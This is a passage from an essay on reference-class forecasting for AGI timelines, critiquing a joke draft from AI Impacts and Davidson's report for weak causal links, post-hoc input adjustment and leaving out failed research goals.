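People can pick whichever reference class supports the answer they already have. A sceptic might compare strong AI to fusion power, which physicists have been working on since the 1950s. An enthusiast replies with the Manhattan Project, which produced an atomic bomb in about three years. The sceptic then points out that physicists in 1942 already understood fission, and offers another example. Forecasters call this *reference class tennis*.

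On 1 April 2021, Katja Grace of AI Impacts published a set of joke drafts and asked readers for "methodological critique" (Grace, 2021). *How much hardware will we need to create AGI?*, a draft she credits to Asya Bergal, used the weights of random objects as a reference class for the hardware. A commenter worried about reference class tennis suggested adding a tennis racket, ball and court to the list, which would also increase the sample size.

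The joke works because the method follows all three of Flyvbjerg's steps. It picks a class of objects, finds the distribution of their weights, and places AGI somewhere in that distribution. With enough objects, the average could have a small margin of error. But the estimate would be the same if AGI needed a million times more hardware, because the weight of a tennis ball doesn't depend on anything that makes AGI hard to build.

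### Choosing a class that can inform

A useful reference class therefore needs a causal link to the quantity being estimated. The cost of past software projects is relevant to the cost of a new one because programmers make similar mistakes on both. Davidson's research goals are relevant to strong AI because scientists pursued them in similar ways, with funding that depended on their progress. The link he draws between a technology's effect on society and the difficulty of building it is weaker, because a big reward attracts more effort, which could make the technology arrive sooner.

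It also helps to choose the members of a reference class before seeing what estimate they lead to. Davidson chose his four classes because he could get usable numbers from them, not because they were the most relevant. He also wrote that he sometimes adjusted his inputs if the resulting chance of AGI seemed unreasonable. Adjusting inputs like this is a sensible way to express an opinion consistently, but the result is not independent evidence for that opinion. AI Impacts did better with mathematics, because it did not select the conjectures for their difficulty.

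Leaving out failures can greatly change an estimate. If research goals like AGI take a median of 75 years, the starting odds are 1 in 76. But the 11 goals on Davidson's list are all successes. Suppose scientists pursued another 22 for just as long and never reached them. Then only a sixth of the 33 goals succeeded within 75 years, and the starting odds fall to 1 in 376. Davidson tried to allow for this with his conservative estimate, but nobody has made a full list of abandoned goals. Kahneman's expert did include the teams that had given up, and their failure should have worried his colleagues more than the seven years.

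The best evidence for a reference class is that it has predicted similar cases before. Reference classes have a good record for railways and roads because governments build many of them and can compare the forecasts with the actual costs. Strong AI will arrive only once, so its forecasters would have to test their classes on smaller goals, for example by using Davidson's odds to predict when AI would master particular games, examinations or jobs. His report barely tests the odds this way, and he says they are probably insensitive to small changes in the definition of AGI. A method that gives almost the same date for an easier goal and a harder one is little help in estimating how difficult either is.
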